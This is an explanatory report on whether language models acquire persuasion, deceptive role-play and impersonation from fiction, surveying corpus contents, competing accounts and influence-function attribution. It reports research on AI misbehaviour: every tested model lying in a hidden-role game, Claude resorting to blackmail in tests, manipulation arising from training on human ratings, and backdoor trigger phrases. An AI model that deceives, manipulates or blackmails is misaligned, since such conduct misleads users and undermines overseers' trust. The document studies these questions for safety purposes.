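# Do language models learn persuasion and impersonation from fiction and drama?

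## The abilities, the genres and the stages of training

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text, including novels, film subtitles, song lyrics, news reports, forum threads, scientific papers and computer code. The trained model can change a reader's opinion through argument, speak as a character who lies, and imitate a named author's style. Fiction is an obvious possible source of these abilities, since novels and scripts are full of people doing these things. Elkins (2026) argues in *The AI-Fiction Paradox* that fiction concentrates unusually powerful patterns for modelling human behaviour, and that an AI system that mastered them could manipulate people at scale.

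If models learn persuasion and impersonation mainly from fiction, developers could make them safer by training them on less of it. If these abilities come mostly from other writing, or from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, removing novels would lose something useful and do little for safety. No known experiment has tested this directly by training a model without fiction or drama and then measuring how well it persuades or impersonates.

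*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) turned the hidden-role party game Secret Hitler into a written scenario. The model receives an invented transcript of earlier rounds and the secret role of fascist team leader. In round six, the other players demand that it state its side. It will probably lose if it tells the truth but may win by lying, and nothing enforces the rule against lying. All 38 models gave a false answer at least once, as did all six that played a version with teams called Snails and Slugs.

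The models may have learned to lie this way from spy novels and heist films, forum threads in which people play such games, strategy guides that explain when to bluff, or court opinions that describe frauds in detail. DeLeeuw and colleagues suspect instead that deception grows out of training that rewards success under weak oversight. Their experiment documents the lie but does not establish its origin.

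### Four abilities and how to measure them

*Persuasion* means changing what a reader or listener believes or intends, and it need not involve falsehood. The standard measure is a randomised experiment in which one group reads the model's text, a control group reads something unrelated, and both then state their attitude on a scale. If the first group averages 56 out of 100 and the control group 50, the text moved opinion by six points. Asking people how persuasive a text seems is easier but gives weaker evidence, since a reader can admire an argument without changing their opinion.

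*Deceptive role-play* means speaking as a character who misleads others within the exchange. A user who asks a model to play a confidence trickster, and then plays the victim, knows that the deception is an act. Researchers measure this ability by putting the truth in the model's instructions and counting the statements that contradict or conceal it. DeLeeuw and colleagues count output as deceptive if it misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading, or leaves out information that the model has received. They define deception by observable behaviour, so the count does not depend on whether a model has beliefs.

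*Impersonation* means passing as a particular person, or simply as a human, to someone who does not know otherwise. It is measured here by how often judges are wrong. If judges must pick the human out of a pair, guessing would make them right 50% of the time. Elkins cites a study by Porter and Machery in which nonexpert readers were more likely to attribute poems to a human when they were by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, than when they were by canonical poets. This is an easy version of the test for the model because readers cannot ask it questions.

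*Voice mimicry* means reproducing the manner of a particular writer, character or speaker. In this report, the term refers to written style unless speech is specified. Researchers can test it by asking readers who know the author to judge the imitation, or by running software that attributes texts to authors based on word choice and sentence patterns.

A text can easily show one of these abilities without the others. A good parody of Faulkner imitates his style without deceiving anybody, and a fake message from a bank can deceive its reader with very little skill in style. A finding about the origin of one ability is therefore only weak evidence about the origins of the others.

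### Capability and propensity

A model's *capability* is what it can do when asked or trained to, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do unasked. The Secret Agenda result is mostly evidence of capability. The experimenters ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, and a finding that a model lied "at least once" shows that it can tell the lie, but not how often it would. Hidden-role games also invite bluffing, so even a high rate of lying in one would not predict how the same model behaves when a customer asks about a refund.

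Capability is also hard to measure, because the result depends on elicitation, or how hard the tester tries to bring the ability out. Elkins reports that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on the means of access, the prompt and the workflow, and warns that claims about what a model cannot do may be claims about elicitation. This warning applies to any test of a model trained without novels. If the model plays a trickster badly, it may lack the skill, or the prompt may have failed to elicit it.

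Fiction might teach a model to lie convincingly, or it might add no skill and only make the model more likely to produce a deceptive character.

### The stages of training

Predicting the next word is an old task, which Roland and So (2026) illustrate in *Generative AI & Fictionality* with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. An early language model would count how often "me" follows "Call" in a collection of text, then how often "Ishmael" follows "me", and turn the counts into probabilities. A modern model instead estimates the probabilities with a neural network, which can handle sequences that never occurred in its data and uses far more of the preceding text.

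*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across the whole corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually detailed figures. Pretraining covers about 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens follows, combining the best of the earlier data with mathematics, code, question-answering and instruction-following examples. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, train it to handle long documents. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. Building it takes over 90% of the computing.

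*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo's developers trained the model first on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Midtraining and post-training overlap somewhat, since Olmo's midtraining data already included instruction-following examples.

The stages matter because removing novels from the pretraining corpus changes only what the model learns in pretraining. If a habit of flattering or pressuring the user comes from rewards in post-training, it can appear in a model that was never trained on novels.

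### Genre and topic

*Genre* here means a kind of text defined by its form and purpose, such as a novel, a screenplay, a news report or a forum debate. *Topic* is what the text is about. A novel and a safety paper that are both about treacherous AI share a topic but differ in genre. An experiment that removes both from the training data can't show whether fiction itself has an effect on the model.

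*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) built separate classifiers for the topic and the "format" of web pages, where format covers style, purpose and origin and is close to genre. Its instructions to the labelling model give a book excerpt about a first date the topic "Social Life", not "Literature". Across the corpus, the two labels are only weakly related. Their normalised mutual information, which is 0 for independent labels and 1 for labels that fully determine each other, is about 0.10. When an algorithm grouped the pages by similarity, the groups matched topic (0.46) far better than format (0.13). A researcher who groups training data by similarity will therefore mostly find groups that share a subject, and can easily miss genre.

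Even the format labels fit this question imperfectly. "Creative Writing" includes short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. Film transcripts are grouped under "Audio Transcript" with podcasts, lectures and court hearings, so scripted drama has no label of its own.

It is also unclear which property of fiction models would learn these abilities from. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, on twelve narrative features. One is focalisation, the degree to which a passage presents events through a character's eyes. Creative writing scores high on it, but so do personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections. Reddit and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, both score high on focalisation and conflict. If models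 learn to speak as somebody else from text with a strong point of view, much of that text is not fiction. However, the researchers did not test any effect on models, and they deliberately oversampled narrative passages, so their scores do not show how common such text is.

### How much fiction the known corpora contain

Early models were trained on a lot of fiction. According to Roland and So, the first GPT was trained only on BookCorpus, and Google's BERT on BookCorpus and Wikipedia. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined the BookCorpus files and found free self-published e-books, 985 million words in all, with almost no nonfiction. Romance made up 26.1% of the books, fantasy 13.6%, and a separate vampire category 5.4%. Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were distinct.

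Books3, a later and much larger collection from a pirate site, mixes fiction and nonfiction. Roland and So write of a "massive preponderance of fiction" in the training data of Meta's LLaMA models, but they cite a figure of only about a third of some 170,000 books. Elkins gives a figure of roughly 60,000 works of fiction. Both figures come from Alex Reisner's reporting in *The Atlantic*, so they are not independent.

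Books3 is also part of the Pile, a public corpus. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists every component. By bytes, Books3 makes up 12.07% of the mix, Project Gutenberg 2.17%, film and television subtitles 1.55%, an extended BookCorpus 0.75% and YouTube subtitles 0.60%. Gao and colleagues chose books partly for "coherent storytelling" and film subtitles partly because they might help with screenwriting. A third of Books3 and all of Gutenberg, the film and television subtitles and BookCorpus add up to about 8.5% of the mix, which is a rough estimate of the share of fiction and scripted dialogue. The estimate assumes that novels are as long as other books, counts documentaries as drama, and leaves out stories on ordinary web pages.

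Those web pages now matter more than the book collections, because recent corpora consist mostly of web text. The next table, from Wettig and colleagues, gives shares of tokens in per cent. The first column describes a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens. Two others show what remains after filtering for educational value (FineWeb-Edu) and for resemblance to a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations (DCLM), and another describes a mixture tuned for two question-answering benchmarks.

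| Format | Web corpus | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | Tuned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Audio transcripts | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 6.2 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 4.5 |

Even a 1.9% share of a corpus this size is 3.8 billion tokens, well over the total in BookCorpus. A developer can nearly triple the share of creative writing, or cut it to a sixth, through a choice that has nothing to do with fiction.

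The share of fiction in a training corpus is hard to determine even when the data are public, as they are for Olmo 3. Web pages supply 76.1% of its tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.89%, and the rest comes from mathematics, scientific papers and encyclopaedias. It has no separate source of novels or subtitles. The developers sorted the web pages by topic, not format, so *Olmo 3* gives no figure for fiction. If creative writing had the same 1.9% share of those pages as in the table, it would be about 1.4% of the mix. But their quality filter resembles the DCLM one, which favours creative writing, while their topic weights favour science and software, and the published totals don't show which had the larger effect.

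### What developers do not disclose

Even such estimates cannot be made for the leading commercial models. Two book collections each made up 8% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but OpenAI never documented what was in them. In court records, a Meta employee calls books "actually more important than web data" for training, but Elkins points out that the records do not show which genres made the books valuable.

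Openness has since declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on transparency, and their average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the areas where companies revealed least.

European Union law now requires a public summary of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". The template reports the size of the data only in coarse bands (Maynard, *EU AI Act Training Transparency*), so a reader cannot work out a genre's share. Many summaries are also missing. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that OpenAI had filed one for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and that no summary mentioned the data sources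 disputed in current lawsuits.

### What "disproportionately" means

The claim under examination is that these abilities come *disproportionately* from fiction. To make that testable, divide a genre's share of the influence on some behaviour by its share of the training tokens:

$$D = \frac{\text{share of influence}}{\text{share of tokens}}$$

A D of 1 means that a genre contributes exactly as much influence as its size would predict. Suppose that fiction makes up 2% of a corpus's tokens and accounts for 10% of the influence on a model's lines as a confidence trickster. Its D is then 10/2, or 5. If forum threads make up 8% of the tokens and account for 24% of the influence, their D is only 3, but they contribute more than twice as much in total. Fiction has more influence per token in this example, but 90% of the influence comes from other text, so a developer could not conclude from fiction's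 high D that removing it would remove the ability.

The ratio D also depends on how a study counts training data and influence. Gutenberg makes up 1.3% of the Pile's raw bytes but 2.17% of the data a model trains on, because the corpus repeats it. For the same amount of influence, D is about 1.6 times as large with the raw share as with the repeated one. Influence can also be negative, since a document can make an output less likely, so researchers need to report which scores they add up.

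Researchers can use three kinds of evidence. Attribution methods, such as influence functions, estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular output. In ablation studies, researchers train otherwise identical models with and without some body of text and compare what they do. In studies of internal representations, they look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a character, a lie or a style, and check which kinds of text activate them.

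## Three accounts of where these abilities come from

According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a model may write persuasive or deceptive text for at least three reasons. Its pretraining data contained examples of such text, later training rewarded it, or the model has learned that an instruction like "persuade X to donate money to charity" tends to precede an attempt at persuasion. Hardly anyone relies on only one of these explanations. An instruction can only draw on what the model learned in training, so the main disagreement is about the roles of pretraining and later training. Those who emphasize pretraining disagree about whether fiction matters most or whether human writing of every kind does.

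### Fiction and drama as the main source

Elkins makes the fullest case for fiction. She argues that it is dense with causal chains that run from a person's inner state through action to social consequence, while many other genres give only the outcome or an analysis of it. For example, a news report might state that a man cheated his business partner, while a novel can follow the resentment that led to the decision, the friendly lunch at which he concealed it, and the partner's slow discovery.

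Several of the features she lists bear directly on deception. Novels show what a character thinks alongside what the character says. They follow many people who each know only part of what is happening, and much of the dialogue means something other than its literal words. These features could matter a great deal to a program that learns by predicting text. A real fraudster's letter contains nothing to mark it as a lie, whereas a novel usually tells the reader that a character is lying. To predict the next line of a scene of deception well, a model has to track separately what the liar knows, what the liar has claimed and what the victim believes.

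Fiction also shows people changing their minds. Elkins's example is *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a letter from Darcy makes Elizabeth see how badly she has misjudged him. The novel gives a model both the persuasive letter and its effect on Elizabeth, whereas advertisements and sermons rarely include their effect on the audience.

Plays and screenplays offer less of this, since apart from soliloquies and asides they leave thoughts unspoken. What they do offer is speech in many distinct voices, with a name attached to every line. (Film subtitles, the form in which much drama enters training data, usually lack even the names.)

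Roland and So give a reason that is more relevant to impersonation. Journalists write about real people, but novelists have to invent someone with a plausible name, manner and set of aims. Roland and So borrow literary theorist James Phelan's idea that such characters are "somebodies" who pursue their own ends. A chatbot that passes for an ordinary stranger also has to present a convincing person who does not exist. But Roland and So add that developers' belief in the richness of fiction has gone mostly unexamined.

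The fiction account also draws on a theory of what an AI assistant is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one of its examples, a base model completes a short story in which Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story, the model has to represent David's hidden aim. Because the Assistant is an AI, the model also draws on what it has read about AIs, and the paper names HAL 9000 and the Terminator as bad role models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude in tests, describing it as a return to expectations that probably came from science fiction.

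Elkins concedes that diplomatic correspondence is full of subtext, scientific papers record corrected errors, and ethnographies describe complicated social worlds. She claims only that fiction may contain these patterns more densely. She also argues that models trained on thousands of novels still can't control emotion across a long story, and she calls the resulting flatness an inadvertent safeguard. If she is right, mastery of long emotional arcs can't explain how models already persuade people, so the fiction account has to rely on skills that show within a scene, such as lying, hinting and keeping up a voice.

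### Human writing at large

People persuade and mislead each other in sales copy, forum arguments, charity appeals, interviews and office email, and a web corpus contains all of these. Jones and Bergen suggest that models could pick up argument, rhetoric and emotional language from such text, along with explicit instruction in how to persuade. Models also acquire facts, which may let them persuade people by informing them, and novels are a poor source for this kind of persuasion. Few people can explain how the greenhouse effect works, so a clear explanation from a model may change a reader's mind. Someone who believes an obscure version of a conspiracy theory may never have met a person who knows the counterarguments, but a model may have read them many times.

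A language model can produce some falsehoods without a model of a liar. *AI Deception* (2023) points out that a program trained to imitate human text will also imitate its mistakes, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. The paper counts this as deception because it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than truth. But it differs greatly from lying in a hidden-role game, where the player knows the answer and conceals it.

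The most specific example offered for this account is the Enron corpus, the internal email of an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. The federal energy regulator published the messages during its investigation, and *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses a version with about 517,000 of them. The emails are also part of the Pile. DeLeeuw and colleagues argue that the emails gave models a direct way to learn deceptive patterns and strategies, and put their share of the Pile at about 0.16%. The Pile's own documentation, by Gao and colleagues, gives 0.14%. Gao and colleagues included the emails because the Pile had almost no other email, not because of the fraud.

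The Enron emails are a weaker example than they seem. *Analysis of Communication Pattern with Scammers in Enron Corpus* (2015) concludes, from admittedly problematic data, that the fraudulent employees never discussed their plans by company email for fear of exposure. It is also unclear which messages are deceptive. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) describes an attempt to find verbal signs of deceit in the emails. The deceptive ones used the first person more often, the opposite of what earlier studies of deception had found. A defender of the fiction account could fairly reply that a novel, unlike an inbox, reveals which statements are lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot confirm which commercial models were trained on the emails.

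The case for human writing at large also rests on sources other than the Enron emails. Court opinions, many of which describe a deception and the evidence that exposed it, make up 6.12% of the Pile. Proceedings of the European Parliament add 0.73%, and discussion threads from the technology site Hacker News add 0.62%. With the Enron emails, these sources total 7.6%, not far below the roughly 8.5% for fiction and scripted dialogue. Another 28% is general web pages, which contain some stories but also a great deal of advertising, reviews and opinion.

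The idea that the assistant is a character fits this account too. Marks and colleagues include real people among the sources for that character, and note that predicting a forum thread means simulating the goals and writing styles of everyone in it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, along with whatever values those fragments contain. On that view, characters in novels would be among the speakers but would have no special status.

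This account may fit any result, since any ability must show up somewhere in human writing. To make it testable, its defenders have to claim that D for fiction, meaning fiction's influence relative to its size, is close to 1.

### Later training

In the mildest version of the third account, post-training elicits abilities the model already has. Marks and colleagues give the example of code. A base model trained on good and bad programs can write either, but it often writes bad ones because good code is not always the most likely continuation. Post-training makes good code more likely. Persuasion could work the same way. The training data contains both clumsy and brilliant appeals, a base model reproduces the mixture, and post-training favours whatever people rate highly. Marks and colleagues describe this view as common among developers, but say that the extent to which it is true is very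 poorly understood.

A bolder version is that rewards can teach tactics that no document contains. Jones and Bergen compare persuasion with the board game Go, which researchers have trained programs to play better than the researchers can. A developer could reward a model for changing minds, as measured by clicks, agreement in conversation or another model's ratings, and the model might find weaknesses in human judgement that no author has described. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examines the fabricated claims that appear in this kind of training.

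Training can make a model persuasive even if its developers don't intend it. Many developers train models on human ratings, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that this gives a model an incentive to win approval by any available means, including manipulation. The paper also names novels as a source of examples of manipulation, so it supports more than one account. DeLeeuw and colleagues likewise combine their point about Enron with an explanation based on reward.

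Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the two stages contribute different things. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever character holds a given user's attention, even if none of the characters has engagement as a goal. The manipulation would then come from how the model selects characters, even if every character came from a novel.

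Later training can also hide an ability. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) builds its fiction writer on a base model because assistant training pushes models towards being direct and honest, while writing a novel requires withholding information and letting characters act on false beliefs. An assistant that writes a dull lie in a story may therefore still have the skill to write a better one but no longer be inclined to use it.

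The claim that rewards elicit a latent skill is compatible with both pretraining accounts, because the model must have learned that skill from some body of text. Only the claim that rewards create new skill conflicts with them about where the skill came from.

### What each account predicts

Three changes to training would help distinguish between the accounts. Developers could remove all fiction and replace it with an equal amount of other text, remove only the stories about AI, or keep pretraining fixed and change the training that follows. The table shows the expected result of each change if each account is right about an ability.

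| Main source | All fiction removed | Only stories about AI removed | Post-training changed, pretraining fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction and drama | Large loss of skill, which prompting cannot restore | Skill almost unchanged; the assistant acts less like a fictional AI | Behaviour changes; the underlying skill survives |
| Human writing at large | Small loss, roughly in line with fiction's share of the text | Little change in skill or behaviour | Behaviour changes; the underlying skill survives |
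| Later training | Little change if the same post-training follows | Little change if the same post-training follows | Large change in behaviour, and in skill too if rewards create it |

The prediction in the last column is the same whether these abilities come from fiction or from other human writing, so the column can only show how much post-training matters.

Removing stories about AI from the training data mainly tests a model's propensity to misbehave. Most liars in fiction are human, so the model would lose few examples of lying. If it then misbehaved less often, that would support the idea that assistants copy fictional AIs, but it would not show where the model learned to lie. If it misbehaved just as often, other fiction could still have an influence. *Story Imprinting* (2026) proposes that assistants can absorb traits from human characters who resemble them. The training data would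 still contain many such characters, including helpful doctors and clever advisers.

Each account may be right about a different ability. To imitate Faulkner, a model must have trained on some of his work, or at least on a lot of writing about him, while imitating a particular executive requires that person's emails and interviews. Deceptive role-play seems the most likely to come from fiction, because the task is itself fiction. Persuasion about tax policy probably depends more on facts and arguments, and a habit of flattering users may come mostly from ratings. To pass for human in casual chat, a model has to type like a person in a chat room, and chat logs are better examples of that than novels. A single ability can also have several sources, as when a model learns a character from fiction and the facts that make the character convincing from an encyclopaedia.

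### Where the accounts part

One dispute is over whether attribution methods can detect genre at all. A method that mostly picks up shared words and subjects will trace a con artist's speech to documents about cons, whether novels or police reports. The influence of fiction as a form might also be spread across so many millions of scenes that no single novel ranks highly. Defenders of the fiction account can therefore discount a list of top-ranked documents with few novels, unless the method has first been shown to detect genre when it matters.

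Ablation avoids that problem, but it tests whether a model needs fiction to acquire an ability, not whether a particular model acquired it from fiction. Suppose one model learned to bluff largely from thrillers, and a second model, trained without them, learned to bluff just as well from poker forums. Attribution would correctly trace the first model's bluffing to fiction, and ablation would correctly show that fiction was unnecessary. The ablation result matters more to a developer deciding what to remove from the training data.

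Subject matter is a harder problem for Elkins's argument than it may seem, because her claim is about form. If models learn to deceive by reading characters' thoughts alongside their speech, then a plain report of the same events should teach them less. Researchers could test this by writing up one set of deceptions as both stories and case reports, keeping the facts the same, and training a model on each. If the two models deceived equally well, the subject matter would be responsible. If they differed, the cause might still be the strong point of view that novels share with personal blogs, in which case filtering out fiction would target the wrong feature.

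The accounts also differ over whether the effects of filtering out fiction would last. Users will still include stories in their prompts to a model trained without novels, and anyone with access to its weights can train it further on records of people persuading each other, which Jones and Bergen note is easy to do. If models learn a deep skill in modelling other minds from fiction, a few examples should not be enough to restore it. If other text has already taught most of that skill, or training with rewards can build it directly, a small amount of later training could restore the missing ability.

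## How influence functions trace an output to training documents, and how far they can be trusted

A list of the training documents that most influenced a model's lies could show whether the lies came from novels, but only if the method can detect a genre's effect. Many such lists come from influence functions, a technique that Koh and Liang brought from statistics into deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous maximum of 300 million.

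### From a missing document to a score

Suppose a model playing a confidence trickster writes "I would never ask you for money." Researchers trying to explain this line would call it the *query*. To find out how much one screenplay contributed to it, they could retrain the model on everything except that screenplay and check how much less likely the line became. This drop in likelihood is the *leave-one-out* effect.

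Nobody can measure the effect of leaving out each training document in turn, because each measurement requires another training run. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 146 million sentences, so measuring the effect of every sentence would have taken about 146 million more runs. The results would also be noisy, because two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, and that difference may easily be larger than the effect of a single sentence.

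Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on document z, which is low when the model gives the document's words a high probability. Let J(θ) be the average of these losses over all n documents. Training looks for the parameters θ* at which J is lowest. Now give document z a little extra weight ε:

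$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \big[\, J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta) \,\big]$$

Setting ε to −1/n cancels the document's own contribution to J, which is the same as leaving it out. At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the *gradient*, a list with one slope per parameter. Each slope gives the change in the loss when that parameter increases slightly. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how the parameters move as the document's weight changes:

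$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The matrix H is the *Hessian*, which records how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. Leaving out z corresponds to a change in ε of −1/n, so the parameters shift by H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)/n. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the query q gives the change in the query's loss. The factor 1/n is the same for every document, so researchers drop it, and the influence score is

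$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

A positive score means that the query would become less likely without the document, though some papers use the opposite sign. The document's gradient describes how the document pushes the parameters during training, the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters, and the query's gradient gives the resulting change in the output.

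### How curvature changes the ranking

A model with two parameters shows why the Hessian matters. Suppose its Hessian H has 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. The trickster's line has the gradient (2, 1), a screenplay has (2, 0) and a forum thread has (0, 1.5).

Without the Hessian, the score is a dot product. The screenplay gets 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 and the forum thread gets 2 × 0 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. Multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse of H, diag(1/4, 1), gives (0.5, 1). The screenplay's score then falls to 0.5 × 2 = 1, while the thread's stays at 1.5, so the ranking reverses.

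Sharp curvature means that the rest of the corpus strongly constrains a parameter. The first parameter might control the layout of dialogue, which the model also learns from thousands of other documents, so removing this screenplay would hardly change the model. The second might control something rarer, such as hiding a motive, so a single document can have more effect on it.

Many studies make one more adjustment. They divide every gradient by its own length, so that a few documents with enormous gradients don't dominate the results. The score then becomes a cosine, which depends only on direction. Applied after the correction for curvature, this adjustment produces a tie in the example:

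| Score | Screenplay | Forum thread |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 4 | 1.5 |
| With curvature | 1 | 1.5 |
| With curvature, gradients scaled to equal length | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Each row is a defensible measure of influence, but each ranks the documents differently. Any claim about fiction's share of influence therefore depends partly on the choice of score.

### Approximating the Hessian

The smaller of the two architectures Sindlinger and colleagues trained has 124.8 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries. That matrix is too large to store, let alone invert. The gradients are also large, because each has one entry per parameter. Researchers often compress them with *random projection*, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. The dot products between gradients stay roughly the same after compression.

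*GradSim* takes the least compute of the approximations. It ignores curvature by treating H as the identity matrix, and compares the gradients directly. In the example, it would rank the screenplay first.

*TrackStar* estimates which directions are common among the compressed gradients of the documents and the queries, and gives them less weight. In particular, it reduces the weight of what the queries share, so that a common template does not dominate the results. This is sensible when the queries are quiz questions, but it could backfire in a study of genre. If every query is a scene from a play, TrackStar would also give less weight to the form of a play.

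*K-FAC* approximates the curvature more accurately. It treats each layer of the network separately and replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each parameter. It splits each layer's matrix into two smaller ones, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients coming back through it. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this cuts the number of entries from 5.6 trillion to about 10 million. A small constant called *damping* ensures that the result can be inverted. *EK-FAC*, the version that Grosse and colleagues used, makes another pass over the data to correct the estimated curvature in each direction. In a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked documents almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.97.

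The main theoretical problem, which better approximations would not remove, is that the derivation assumes training has reached a true minimum, and developers normally stop before that. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly. They describe the method as estimating a more local quantity, the effect of a change that stays close to the trained parameters. They expect it to miss abrupt reorganisations inside a network during training. If training on millions of stories led a model to develop a general skill at tracking other minds, as the strongest version of the fiction account claims, influence functions might well fail to trace that skill to the stories.

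Their study also had practical limits. It examined only one type of layer, searched a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and computed influence on pretrained models, even for queries written by a fine-tuned assistant. These limits also apply to its findings about role-play. A study of this kind does not score any post-training data, so it cannot show how much of a behaviour came from post-training.

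Some attribution tools don't estimate the effect of removing training documents. The one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are most similar to an output's, and the paper says this is not a causal estimate. Such a tool would match a trickster's line with passages about tricksters even if the model had learned nothing from them.

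### From documents to genres

A study of genre would add up the scores of all the documents in each genre, average the totals over many queries and divide fiction's total by the grand total. The ratio D compares this share of influence with fiction's share of the tokens. Calculus justifies adding the scores for small changes, because if a developer reduced the weight of every novel very slightly, the combined effect would be the sum of the separate effects.

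Removing every novel is a large change, and the sum of the documents' separate influences can badly underestimate or overestimate its effect. Suppose a novel and a play teach the same skill, and either is enough to learn it. Removing only one of them has no effect, so their leave-one-out effects add up to zero, but removing both eliminates the skill. Now suppose a model needs both a novel about a bank fraud and an encyclopaedia article on how banks work. Removing either one eliminates the skill, so the separate effects add up to twice the effect of removing both. Fiction probably contains a great deal of repetition like that in the first example, which would make its summed influence too low.

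Judging a genre by its highest-ranked documents is also risky. Grosse and colleagues found that a few sequences have very large scores, but that the total influence comes from many sequences. Novels could take all of the top ten places while forum threads contributed more overall. Researchers need random samples from the whole corpus to estimate totals. One shortcut that Grosse and colleagues tested scores only documents that share distinctive words with the query. It would be unsuitable here because it favours documents on the same subject.

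Scaling every gradient to the same magnitude creates another bias, because it gives a three-word line as much potential weight as a long paragraph. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts to Wikipedia sentences, 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling. The same bias would favor drama. If a thousand words of a play are split into 100 lines of speech and a thousand words of an essay into 40 sentences, the play supplies two and a half times as many gradients of equal magnitude, even if the model learned no more from it.

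Scores can also reflect incidental features of a genre. Scripts put a name before each line, and novels use quotation marks and mostly the past tense. A query laid out as a conversation will resemble scripts, interviews and chat logs in format, so a screenplay could score high for that reason alone. Shared vocabulary can mislead in the same way, and a query in Faulkner's style has both problems.

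### An early negative result

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small datasets where they knew which examples should matter, then checked whether the example with the highest influence score was one of them.

In one test, researchers mixed harmful training examples with harmless ones and traced the model's harmful answers back to the examples. When half of the examples were harmful, the influence methods picked a harmful one between 82.5% and 95% of the time. When only 8% were harmful, the methods succeeded between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time for Llama 2 and between 10% and 21% for Mistral. A random pick would have succeeded 8% of the time. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations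 of a training example and an answer, succeeded at least 96% of the time.

The results varied widely between tasks. The influence methods matched arithmetic problems to training problems of the same type at least 94% of the time, but matched sentences to others expressing the same emotion only 27% to 44% of the time. In another test, secret trigger phrases in the training data made the model misbehave. The methods found a training example containing the right phrase at least 72% of the time when there was one phrase, but between 16% and 43% of the time when there were five. This result is discouraging for a study of genre, which has to distinguish several sources that teach similar behaviour.

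Li and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the approximations become so crude in large models that the inverse Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the method does little more than compare gradients. Second, fine-tuning may not reach a stable minimum. Third, a change in parameters may not correspond to a change in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, but 91% of harmful requests succeeded after the harmful fine-tuning and 0.5% after the harmless fine-tuning. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because two changes of equal size can point in different directions, and the influence score takes direction into account through the query's gradient.

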